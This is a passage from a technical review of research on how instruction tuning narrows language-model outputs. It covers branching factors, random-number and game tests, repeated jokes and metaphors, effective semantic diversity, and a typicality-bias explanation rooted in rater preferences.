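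Base models can therefore be very narrow when the text looks like an assistant's reply. The source of this narrowness is unclear. The three models date from 2024 and 2025, so their training text probably contained plenty of chatbot answers, and the "latent" favourites could partly be copies of what earlier tuned models wrote. The researchers' SFT also changed Llama's most common images for nostalgia, language and hope, although the river for time and the shadow for doubt stayed the same. This gives some support to janus's observation that a tuned model can have favourites of its own.

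### Fewer plausible next tokens

The high token probabilities that janus reported can be measured across whole texts. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use the branching factor, which extends the effective number of options from a single token to a text of *N* tokens:

$$B = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N} H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)\right)$$

*H* is the entropy, calculated with natural logarithms, of the model's possible replies to prompt *x*, so *B* is the effective number of options at an average step.

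In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, tuned models usually had a branching factor two to five times lower than their base models. The gap could be even larger at the start of a response, where the branching factor fell from 12 to 1.2 in one example. Small differences compound with each token, so over 50 tokens a branching factor of 3 corresponds to about 7 × 10²³ equally likely texts, and a factor of 1.2 to about 9,000.

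These values depend on the sampling settings. Yang and colleagues applied top-p at 0.9, which leaves only one option wherever the most likely token has a probability of at least 90 percent. Under that setting, every token with a 99 percent probability in janus's screenshots would count as completely certain. Like any token entropy, the measure also doesn't distinguish a choice between synonyms from a choice between plots.

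The branching factor usually fell as a text grew longer, in both base and tuned models. It fell even when the prompt was a meaningless string of random characters. Yang and colleagues also replaced the text a model had generated up to some point with random tokens, then let the model continue. The branching factor jumped and then fell again in both kinds of model. Tuning changed how low the branching factor was and how quickly it fell after the jump.

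Language models apparently become more certain again after a disturbance even without tuning, which bears on janus's attractors, the patterns to which text-davinci-002 returned after someone altered its answer. But the branching factor counts options without recording what they are. A tuned model might return to the same conclusion each time even if a base model reaches a different one. Yang and colleagues didn't compare the content of the continuations, so janus's claim that only the tuned model has attractors remains untested.

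Like Fortier and colleagues, they think that tuning mostly steers a model into narrow paths that the base model already has. In their test, the Llama 3 70B base model wrote the text, and a small tuned model supplied a single word whenever the base model was unsure. Most of these words came early, and the branching factor dropped soon afterwards. The result agrees with the effect of "Sure! Happy to help", but the procedure causes part of the drop itself, because it overrides the base model exactly where it had the most options.

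### Why studies name different stages

Yang and colleagues also measured the branching factor across the training stages of OLMo 2 on a story-writing task. In the 7B model, SFT cut it by 42.3 percent and DPO by 20.5 percent. In the 13B model, DPO had the larger effect, cutting it by 25.6 percent compared with 14.9 percent for SFT. In a separate set of public checkpoints from the RLHFlow and OpenRLHF projects, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO then lowered it to 2.17.

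| Study | Models | Measure | Stage with the largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B Think | Embedding distance, 15 tasks | SFT |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Embedding distance, 15 tasks | SFT, if counted from the base model |
| Peeperkorn and colleagues | OLMo 7B, OLMo 2 7B | Recall and MAUVE, stories | DPO |
| Yang and colleagues | OLMo 2 7B | Branching factor, stories | SFT |
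| Yang and colleagues | OLMo 2 13B | Branching factor, stories | DPO |
| Yang and colleagues | RLHFlow/OpenRLHF | Branching factor, stories | SFT |
| Fortier and colleagues | Olmo 3, Tülu 3 | Embedding similarity, open-ended requests | DPO, with SFT's own effect unmeasured |

Two groups tested OLMo 2 7B on stories and got opposite results. They used different prompts, but their different measures are the more likely reason. SFT could remove most of the choice between tokens while the finished stories still cover much of what people write. DPO could then reduce that coverage with a smaller change in the token probabilities. O'Mahony and colleagues had already found that the two kinds of tuning act differently on tokens and on whole outputs.

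The 38 points attributed to Instruct's SFT and the 23 attributed to DPO are both shares of the base model's diversity. DPO removed 37 percent of the 62 points left after SFT, so the two stages' proportional losses are about equal. If the stages are instead counted in the actual order of training, Instruct's own SFT added variety and DPO caused the model's largest loss.

DPO comes after SFT in all of these pipelines, so its measured effect depends on how much variety SFT has left. DPO removed little from Think, which was already narrow, and a good deal more from Instruct. None of the studies ran DPO directly on a base model, so they don't measure how much variety it would remove by itself.

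## Tests of random choice in base and tuned models

Studies of stories and summaries disagree partly because nobody knows how varied a story or summary ought to be. Asking a model for a random integer from 0 to 10 is a much cleaner test, because each of the eleven integers should come up one time in eleven and none is a better answer than another. Researchers can therefore measure variety without embeddings or a judge of quality. They can also check whether text-davinci-002's preference for 97, which text-davinci-003 did not share, was peculiar to that model.

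### Llama 3.1 with and without tuning

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters. At each size they compared the base model with four tuned versions: Meta's Llama-Instruct, and Tülu 3 after SFT, after DPO and after its final reinforcement learning stage. They asked each model for an integer drawn uniformly from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers per model.

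The base models spread their answers much more evenly than the tuned models. The tuned models' chi-squared statistics, which measure how far counts depart from those expected by chance, were roughly ten times as high or more. Llama-Instruct was the most biased and gave 7 most of the time. The SFT version was the least biased of the tuned models. The base models also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so tuning seems to have strengthened an existing preference in this test.

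West and Potts also tested whether a higher temperature would make the tuned 8B models choose numbers as evenly as the base model. They raised each tuned model's temperature until the entropy of its next token was at least as high as the base model's. The numbers were still less even, because much of the added entropy went to tokens that weren't valid answers. This agrees with janus's experience with the question about bugs, where a higher temperature produced nonsense before it produced variety.

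When the tuned models were asked for ten numbers at once, their most common number of repeats was zero, compared with three for the base models and for true random draws. Ten fair draws from eleven integers contain no repeats only about once in 650 tries. Avoiding repeats makes the overall counts more even, and at 70B all three Tülu versions had more even counts than the base model. An even distribution alone is therefore weak evidence of random choice.

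### Games against an opponent that can see the odds

West and Potts tested the models on games in which a predictable player loses. Each model played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that read the model's probabilities and countered its most likely move. In hide-and-seek, the program searched the most likely hiding place. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

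| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even choice | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu, SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu, DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, full | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base models did best in every column but were still well short of an even choice. In rock-paper-scissors, their most likely move usually had a probability near 50 percent, compared with an ideal of one third. The 70B Llama-Instruct gave one move a probability near 100 percent in some rounds. All the tuned models were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

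Tülu lost more points from DPO than from SFT at rock-paper-scissors, but more from SFT at hide-and-seek. The scores measure predictability rather than playing strength, since an ordinary opponent can't see a model's probabilities.

### Originality in short poems

The third task was to write four-line poems on everyday topics. West and Potts ran contests on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones, each with five poems from the 70B base model, five from Llama-Instruct and five from the full Tülu. Crowd workers compared pairs of poems for originality, pleasantness or overall preference.

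The base model wrote the most original poem on each of the four topics but never the most pleasant. It won one of the four preference contests, but its poems had the lowest median rank for preference, 10.5 out of 15. Preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality.

These results are suggestive, but they rest on only 720 comparisons and don't measure how much a model's outputs vary for the same input. A contest identifies only the best of the 15 poems, so a model could win with one striking poem and four copies of another. The printed poems do show some repetition. One tuned model began all five of its poems about sleep with the word "Softly".

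### What a gap of 14 nats means

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found stronger concentration in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They made each request 200 times at temperature 1.

| Request | Most common answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Integer from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% |
| Coin flip | Heads | 85% |
| Integer from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% |
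| Letter from A to Z | G | 47% |

Another prompt asked for a uniform choice from 1 to 5, and the model gave the same number in 94.3 percent of its answers. The paper's statement that more than 94 percent of calls give the same option on uniform prompts is therefore true only for the two short ranges. When Jang and colleagues told the model not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52 percent of its answers.

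They also told GPT-4o to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and it chose A all 200 times. When they swapped the probabilities, it chose B all 200 times. Always choosing the more likely option would be sensible if the task were to guess the outcome.

Jang and colleagues then examined the scores behind these choices. If the top two tokens differ in score by Δ, the formula for temperature gives the odds between them as

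$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = e^{\Delta/T}$$

The gap Δ is measured in nats, the unit of entropy and log-odds with natural logarithms. It was 14.75 nats on the 70–30 prompt and over 16 on a prompt with five unequal options. A gap of 14 nats means odds of about 1.2 million to 1 at temperature 1. At temperature 2, the highest setting OpenAI's interface allows, the odds are still about 1,100 to 1.

Reducing a 14-nat gap to a 70–30 split would require a temperature of about 16.5. Text usually becomes nonsense at much lower temperatures, as text-davinci-002's did at 1.9.

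Gaps this large occurred only on prompts with unequal proportions. The gap was much smaller for the uniform choice from 1 to 5. If the most likely number has a probability of 94.3 percent at temperature 1, a temperature of 2 would lower it to between 67 and 80 percent, depending on how the other four numbers share the rest, which is still far from the correct 20 percent.

Asking the model to work through a sampling procedure didn't help either. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to draw a number between 0 and 1 and then choose A if it fell below 0.7. Across 200 replies, the numbers ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65, so the answer was always A. The model could state the right proportions when asked, an ability that verbalized sampling relies on.

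The problem matters to researchers who use language models in place of survey respondents. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of people and asked each imaginary person the same opinion question 50 times. In 57 of 100 combinations of person and question, all 50 answers were identical.

### The comparison with base models

GPT-4o's base model isn't public, so those results can't show what tuning contributed. To test the effect of tuning, Jang and colleagues used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the actual and correct probabilities. The distance is 0 for a perfect match. For a uniform choice among five options, the maximum is 0.80, which occurs when a model always gives the same answer.

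| Model | Uniform 1–5: base | Uniform 1–5: tuned | Average of five tasks: base | Average of five tasks: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models weren't reliable either, and all three did badly on the two tasks that called for unequal proportions among five options. The tuned Llama did better than its base on one task, an uneven choice between two options. But on average, each tuned model did worse than its base, including the tuned Mistral, whose public description mentions supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF.

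The comparison is flawed because the base models saw three worked examples and the tuned models saw none. Jang and colleagues controlled for this by using one prompt for both and changing only the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They added the difference between the tuned and base weights to the base model in steps. With the full difference added, Qwen's average distance rose from 0.20 to 0.46, compared with 0.54 in the original test. So the prompt format explains some of the gap, but most of it comes from tuning.

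In OLMo 2, the average distance grew at every stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Extra training without instruction tuning did not increase the distance in a Qwen model. A version trained on far more code had a distance of 0.17, compared with 0.20 for its base model. This makes it less likely that text-davinci-002's bias came only from the extra text and code in its probable base, code-davinci-002.

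Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, extended the comparison to 15 pairs of base and tuned models, none larger than 8 billion parameters. Instead of counting sampled answers, Ansari computed the probability of each integer directly, including the probability that the model stops after writing it. Otherwise "1" would also count the times when the model was about to write "17". All 15 tuned models were less even than their base models on a request for a number from 1 to 30. Converting Ansari's entropies for six pairs into effective numbers of options gives the following:

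| Model | Effective options: base | Effective options: tuned | Favourite: base | Favourite: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 28.5 | 1.0 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 16.8 | 1.0 | 17 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.9 | 4.4 | 22 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.8 | 6.5 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 29.1 | 13.4 | 19 | 17 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 28.3 | 24.4 | 17 | 17 |

The loss ranges from slight to total, so it evidently depends heavily on how a developer tunes the model. Ansari's base models also received examples that the tuned models did not, but this probably doesn't explain the result, because Jang's fixed-prompt test produced a similar one.

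Only three of the 15 tuned models kept their base model's favourite, which supports janus's claim that a tuned model's preferences don't follow the base model's order. Some of these changes mean little, because a favourite with 4.5 percent in a nearly even spread is barely a preference. The change is clearer in Qwen3 1.7B, whose base model gave 17 a probability of 18 percent. Tuning reduced that to 0.04 percent and raised 15 to 99 percent.

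### Shared favourites on short ranges only

Models mostly give the same number when the range is short. Ansari tested most of the tuned models with two prompt formats, and 7 was the most common answer from 1 to 10 in 28 of the 33 combinations of model and format. Ian Leslie's newsletter The Ruffian reports a similar test by the consultancy Springboards, in which GPT answered 7 in 92 of 100 tries, Claude in 90 and Gemini in all 100. But 7 was also the most common answer for 11 of Ansari's 16 base models, so tuning can't be the only source of the agreement.

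From 1 to 100 there is much less agreement. The most common favourite in Ansari's tuned models was 42, in 13 of the 33 combinations, followed by 73 in six. Jang and colleagues found five different favourites among six chat models:

| Model | Favourite from 1 to 100 | Share of 200 answers | Different numbers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 |
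| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 |

None of them favoured 97. GPT-5.4 came closest to chance, which would produce about 87 different numbers in 200 draws. Tuning therefore doesn't always cause severe concentration, though OpenAI hasn't explained what made this model different.

The exact shares are uncertain. *GPT-4o Behavioral Fingerprint*, a web page based on an open dataset from July 2026, also reports 42 as that model's most common answer, but in only 13 of 30 answers. The difference from 78 percent is probably due to the wording of the prompt or a change in the model, since chance is unlikely to explain it. The companion page *GPT-4.1 Behavioral Fingerprint* reports 47 in 22 of 30 answers for a closely related OpenAI model. Gwern's *‘AI mode collapse’ directory* also lists a 2026 test by Jacobs, which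 found that ChatGPT's picks from 1 to 100 weren't uniform.

### How closely the models match people

People also favor 7, but much less than GPT-4o does. Ansari cites studies in which 28 percent of 1,770 people chose 7 when asked for a number from 0 to 9. GPT-4o chose it in 97 percent of its answers when asked for a number from 1 to 10. If the model had learned to imitate the spread of human answers, it should have chosen 7 far less often.

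For numbers from 1 to 100, the evidence on human choices is less consistent. Nelson (2013), in *The Consistency of Random Numbers*, asked one group of people for a random number and another for their favourite number. The most common random picks were 5, 67 and 69, which tied. The number 42 stood out among the favourites, so a model may pick it because it is famous, not because people choose it at random. An informal YouTube survey of 200,000 people, cited in *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025), found that they tended to choose 7, 37, 73 and 77. GPT-5.4's 73 is on that list, but 47 and 53 are not.

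Models resemble people more in the numbers they avoid. Ansari found that when choosing from 1 to 100, tuned models almost never picked multiples of ten, while base models picked them about as often as chance would predict. According to Ansari, the psychological studies cited in that work show no similar habit in people. In the YouTube survey, however, multiples of ten were the least popular picks, apparently because they seemed too neat to be random. Tuning may therefore bring out a human idea of what a random number looks like, but no study has traced the habit to particular training data.

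### Why numbers say little about stories

A model that picks random numbers evenly does not necessarily produce varied writing. A random number is a single choice among equally good options. A story involves hundreds of choices, many of which should favor some options over others, and nobody can write down the correct probabilities for its plots. A model could also learn from a few thousand examples to pick integers evenly and still end every story the same way. Text-davinci-003, for example, had no strong preference for 97, but it wrote poems that Gwern compared to greeting cards.

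The variety of short verbal answers differs a good deal by topic. Jang and colleagues asked tuned models open questions 200 times each and calculated the entropy of the answers, which can be converted to an effective number of different answers. For Qwen3 8B, this number was about 1.5 when the model was asked for its city of residence and about 7 when it was asked for the most important problem. For Llama 3.1 8B, the numbers were about 29 and 123, although that model was heavily biased on the uniform choice from 1 to 5. Its 123 answers may include many wordings of the same few problems, because the count treated any difference beyond capitals, punctuation and articles as a new answer.

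## Tests of sameness in stories, jokes and essays

janus's greentext about LaMDA's lawyer was one prompt with a handful of completions. From 2023 on, researchers tested jokes, essays and other open-ended writing on a larger scale, first with single OpenAI models and later with dozens of models from different companies. They found a great deal of repetition, though most of them had no base model for comparison. One group also argues that if only usable outputs count, tuned models are the more varied ones.

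### A thousand jokes

For *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT between January and March 2023. They worded the request ten ways, such as "I would love to hear a joke", and started a new conversation each time so that earlier jokes could not influence later ones. After they merged versions that differed only slightly in wording, 25 jokes made up over 90 percent of the total.

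ChatGPT's most common joke, about a scarecrow who wins an award for being outstanding in his field, came up 140 times in 1,008 replies. That joke and three others, about a tomato, a math book and atoms, made up half the collection. Based on the printed counts, two randomly chosen replies would contain the same joke at least 7 percent of the time, as if ChatGPT were choosing among no more than about 14 equally likely jokes. All but one of the replies had a question-and-answer format.

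All 25 jokes were already on the internet in the same wording. About half of the remaining 99 were variations on them, such as a duck crossing the road instead of a chicken. ChatGPT produced newer material when Jentzsch and Kersting gave it a subject. When they asked repeatedly for a joke about machine learning, the answers differed, though all had the usual format and weren't very funny. These were only a few hand-made examples, but they suggest that ChatGPT repeated itself most when the request didn't specify a subject.

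The experiment clearly shows the repetition but not its cause. The scarecrow joke appears many times in web text, so a base model trained on that text may favour it too. People who are asked for a joke also tend to repeat one they have heard, and the experiment had no human group to show how often they would pick the same one.

### Essays written with a model's help

For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 writers to produce essays of about 300 words on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. In each session, a writer completed three essays on different topics, one alone, one with a base model and one with a tuned model. With either model, the writer could press a key to see five possible continuations. Writers had to ask for suggestions at least five times per essay but could reject them all. The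 experiment produced 100 essays for each condition, ten on each topic.

The tuned model, which the paper calls InstructGPT, was text-davinci-003, whereas janus had examined text-davinci-002. The base model was davinci, but text-davinci-003 was tuned from code-davinci-002, so the comparison mixes the effects of tuning with those of extra training on text and code.

To compare the essays' content, Padmakumar and He had GPT-3.5 Turbo reduce each essay to a list of key points. They measured how much each list overlapped with the lists from the other nine essays on the same topic using Rouge-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. They also grouped similar key points and counted the distinct ones.

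| Measure | Alone | With davinci | With text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap of key points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Distinct key points, as a share of all | 79.2% | 77.9% | 73.8% |
| Distinct five-word sequences, as a share of all | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

Essays written with text-davinci-003 overlapped 8 percent more than those written alone, a statistically significant difference. Overlap among essays written with davinci did not differ significantly from overlap among those written alone. The share of distinct key points depends on how similar two points must be to count as one, but essays written with text-davinci-003 had the lowest share at all four similarity thresholds tested.

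The effect on the essays was small partly because people typed about two thirds of the text themselves. The models differed much more in their suggestions, where the average overlap among the five continuations offered was 0.20 for text-davinci-003 and 0.11 for davinci. This fits Gwern's impression that davinci wrote more varied poems.

The software recorded every keystroke, so the researchers could separate the writers' own words from the model's. The writers' own phrases and key points were about as varied with one model as with the other, so people didn't seem to start writing like the model, at least over a single session. The extra repetition came from text the model supplied.

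The overlap result warrants some caution because the test treats the essays' scores as independent when they are not. Every comparison of two essays counts towards both their scores, and the same people wrote in all three conditions. A separate test on the share of distinct key points also showed a significant difference.

### Repetition within a model and agreement between models

Repetition within a model (low per-input diversity) is different from agreement between models. If one model always compares time to a river and another always compares it to a thief, each repeats itself every time but they never agree. If two models both choose evenly from the same ten metaphors, answers from different models match as often as answers from the same model. Agreement between models matters to anyone who hopes to get more variety by asking several of them.

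*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured both. It used 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, including some for mottos, short stories and product descriptions. More than 70 models each answered every request 50 times at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. The paper discusses 25 of the models in detail.

The average similarity between the embeddings of a model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of model-request combinations. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. So a model's answers were usually closer to one another than to another model's, but not by much. Some pairs of models also shared phrases. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models produced an identical motto, which is less surprising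 because the same company made both.

Rewording a request did little to vary the answers. In a test with 42 models and 30 requests, the average similarity was 0.82 among answers to the same wording and 0.78 between answers to the original wording and answers to a paraphrase. More open requests didn't produce much more variety either. The average similarity was 0.80 for requests that at least one human rater thought had more than 20 reasonable answers, and 0.84 for the others.

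These results come from finished models, so they can't show what tuning contributed. Jiang and colleagues leave tests of base models to future work. The cause of agreement between models is especially hard to trace. Companies train on much of the same web text, may train on text that other companies' models wrote, and probably tune towards similar ideas of a good answer. Any of these could make two models write the same slogan. Some shared favourites may also predate a model's own tuning, since the base models favoured a river or a thief as soon as the text began like an assistant's reply.

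### How similar is too similar

The meaning of a similarity of 0.8 depends on what it is compared with. Jiang and colleagues mention, only as a guide to the scale, that answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Two answers to the same request will score far higher even if their ideas differ, because they share a topic, much of their vocabulary and usually a format.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how similar answers to the same request are when they express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor for time. They used responses from 43 models, which the original researchers gave them. When a language model sorted the answers by idea, pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70, and 20 percent exceeded 0.8. When a clustering program sorted the answers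 by their embeddings, the median was 0.72, and 32 percent exceeded 0.8.

In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61 percent of all pairs of answers had a similarity above 0.8, even with a temperature of 2 and a decoding method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The ratio is rough because the chart behind the 61 percent seems to count averages over whole sets of answers, not single pairs. The comparison with pairs that have different ideas still shows some repetition, but much less than a comparison with unrelated answers would suggest.

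Counting ideas directly avoids the problem with embeddings. The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a plot of metaphors about time, with a large region for rivers and a smaller one for weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each response compared time to. In 2,150 responses from the 43 models, which were not the same selection as in the plot, 90 percent compared time to a river and 3 percent to weaving. They object to the description of two clusters because the responses contain one common metaphor and many rare ones.

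Their count suggests less variety in the time metaphors than the plot did, and it is good evidence that different models give similar answers. Each model gave 50 responses, and 10 percent of all the responses had no river, so at most four models could have left it out every time, and the rest must have used it at least once.

However, time had the least variety within a model when Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for metaphors on 12 topics. Across all 12, the average similarity within a model was 0.805. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the repetition was not limited to older systems.

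Neither group knows how often people would choose a river, which was a common metaphor for time long before language models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out with a small online survey but didn't use the answers, because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Counting only usable outputs

The main contrary result comes from Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. They argue that variety has little practical value if the outputs are useless. Their measure, effective semantic diversity, counts the different meanings among the valid outputs and divides by the number of all outputs:

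$$D = \frac{\big|\{\,S(g) : g \in P,\ V(g) = 1\,\}\big|}{K}$$

*P* is the set of *K* outputs for one prompt, *V*(*g*) is 1 if output *g* is valid and 0 otherwise, and *S*(*g*) is the meaning of *g*. Suppose a base model gives ten outputs with ten different meanings, three of them valid, and a tuned model gives ten valid outputs, two for each of five meanings.

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
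| Different outputs out of 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Usable outputs | 3 | 10 |
| Different usable outputs | 3 | 5 |
| Effective semantic diversity | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The base model's outputs are twice as varied as the tuned model's when all of them are counted, but the tuned model produces more usable outputs to choose from. Only the tuned model has repeats among its usable outputs.

This ranking depends on the number of outputs. If 30 percent of the base model's outputs are usable and it never repeats itself, while the tuned model produces only its five kinds, the base model has more usable kinds after about 17 outputs, and 30 after 100. Someone would still have to pick out the usable ones, which is easy for programs that a computer can test but laborious for stories. Shypula and colleagues drew 32 outputs per prompt, so their results don't show what happens with much larger samples.

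### Programs with no set task

Their strictest test used computer programs, because a computer can check what a program does. They took 108 problems from programming competitions and removed the task, leaving only a description of the input, an example and the name of the function to write. Given a list of four numbers, for instance, one program might add them and another might sort them. A program was valid if it ran without error and returned something for every test input. Two valid programs counted as having the same meaning if they returned the same results for all the inputs.

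The models were the base versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, Meta's own tuned versions, and the Tülu models that other researchers had made from the same bases. Every kind of post-training increased effective semantic diversity, and the average gain over the base models was large, at 1.34 standard deviations. Models trained with reinforcement learning scored significantly higher than SFT models, but DPO models did not. By contrast, an embedding measure that ignored validity showed less variety after post-training.

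When Shypula and colleagues compared only valid programs, the DPO and reinforcement learning models, taken together, repeated meanings more often than SFT models. Preference tuning had thus made the working programs more alike, but this was outweighed by the increase in how many programs worked. The paper's results for valid programs don't include base models, so they show only what happened after SFT. Olmo 3's correct answers also became more alike after tuning.

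The paper describes these programs as high-quality, but the standard is low, since a program that returned the number 1 for every input would be valid. The results show that tuned models write a larger number of distinct programs that run, but not how many of those programs would be useful.

### Stories scored by a judge

Stories have no such test, so for 100 story prompts from Reddit the researchers used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, as the judge. It rated each story's quality and each pair's similarity on scales that they converted to run from 0 to 1. The score for a pair of stories *g* and *h* is

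$$d(g,h) = V(g)\,V(h)\,\big(1 - \mathrm{Sim}(g,h)\big)$$

with *V* now standing for quality. Two excellent stories with much the same plot can therefore score as high as two mediocre ones that differ a lot. With qualities of 0.9 and a difference of 0.25, a pair scores 0.20. With qualities of 0.58 and a difference of 0.6, it also scores 0.20. Whether those pairs are equally useful is a matter of judgment that the formula settles in advance.

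Shypula and colleagues report that post-training increased effective diversity in stories too, and that preference-tuned models did better than SFT models. The scores in their appendix support only part of this. The table shows these scores for the versions of Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over three prompt formats, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Version | Quality | Difference between stories | Effective diversity |
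|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 33 | 72 | 9 |
| Tülu 3, SFT | 57 | 59 | 19 |
| Tülu 3, DPO | 88 | 32 | 19 |
| Tülu 3, full | 89 | 28 | 19 |
| Llama-Instruct | 29 | 51 | 4 |

SFT doubled the effective diversity, almost entirely by improving the stories. DPO improved them further but also made them much more alike, so effective diversity stayed about the same. In the 70B models, it fell slightly, from 19.4 after SFT to 18.5 after DPO and 18.1 in the full version. The sharp drop in how much the stories differed is consistent with the loss of semantic diversity in Olmo 3's fiction.

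Meta's own tuned models don't fit the paper's conclusion. At all four sizes, from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 70B, they had lower average effective diversity than the base model. The judge also often rated their stories lower than the base model's. That is odd for models tuned to please readers, and it may mean that the prompt formats didn't suit them. The Tülu SFT and DPO versions scored above the base model at every size, so the gain in usable variety holds for Tülu but not for all tuned models.

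The tuned models' stories had more varied wording than the base models', measured by the number of distinct four-word sequences. The increase was statistically significant but tiny. Every model scored between 96 and 99.5 out of 100, and the average for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 97.9 in the base model to 98.9 after DPO.

The results for stories also depend on how the judge scores quality. In West and Potts's poetry contests, human readers' overall preferences followed pleasantness and were almost unrelated to originality. If GPT-4.1 mini scores stories similarly, it would rate some of the most original ones as barely usable, and effective diversity would understate the variety of base models' stories.

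## Why tuning narrows outputs: typicality bias and other explanations

In West and Potts's poetry contests, readers' overall preferences depended on how pleasant a poem was and had almost nothing to do with its originality. If the people who rate a model's answers have similar tastes, training on their ratings could make the model more conventional even if the rest of the training worked perfectly. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea mathematically. It calls raters' preference for familiar text typicality bias and explains it with findings from psychology. For example, people tend to like something more after seeing it several times, and to judge text that is easy to read as truer and better.

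### How a taste for familiar text narrows a model

Zhang and colleagues assume that a rater's judgment depends on how good a response is and on how familiar it sounds. They measure familiarity by the probability the base model gives the response, because that model has learned from huge amounts of text which wording is conventional. The reward for a response *y* to a prompt *x* is then

$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x) + \epsilon(x)$$

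The weight α is the strength of the bias. The noise term ε depends only on the prompt, so it changes every response's reward equally and has no effect on the result.

The exact solution of the RLHF objective, which already appeared in the comparison with FeedME's filter, is

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

*Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The model π\* maximizes the RLHF objective because the objective equals β ln *Z* minus β times the KL divergence of π from π\*. The first term doesn't depend on the tuned model π, and the divergence is never negative and is zero when π equals π\*.

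Putting the biased reward into this solution gives

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Among equally good responses the last factor is the same and cancels, so tuning simply raises the base probabilities to the power γ. Suppose a base model has five equally good answers:

| Answer | Base model | γ = 2 | γ = 6 |
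|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 40% | 69% |
| B | 25% | 28% | 23% |
| C | 20% | 18% | 6% |
| D | 15% | 10% | 1% |
| E | 10% | 4% | 0.1% |
| **Effective number of answers** | 4.7 | 4.0 | 2.3 |

γ is 2 when α equals β, and 6 when α is five times β. The raters don't have to dislike answer E. A slight preference for the familiar is enough to decide between answers of equal quality, and a weak KL penalty magnifies it.

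Zhang and colleagues compare the effect to a lower temperature, although janus found that a higher temperature did not bring variety back. Typicality bias could still produce a stock answer that a higher temperature doesn't remove, because the exponent γ applies to whole responses, whereas temperature applies to one token at a time. Suppose a base model starts half its replies with "There" and always continues them with the same stock text. It starts the other half with "Well" and continues with one of 100 equally likely texts. The stock reply has a probability of 50 percent and each of the others 0.5 percent. At γ = 2, the stock reply rises to 99 percent. Sampling this tuned model at a temperature of 2 lowers the stock reply only to 91 percent.

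### Evidence that raters have the bias

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset of responses with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and used two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM-4.5, to calculate how familiar each response was. They then fitted α in the formula

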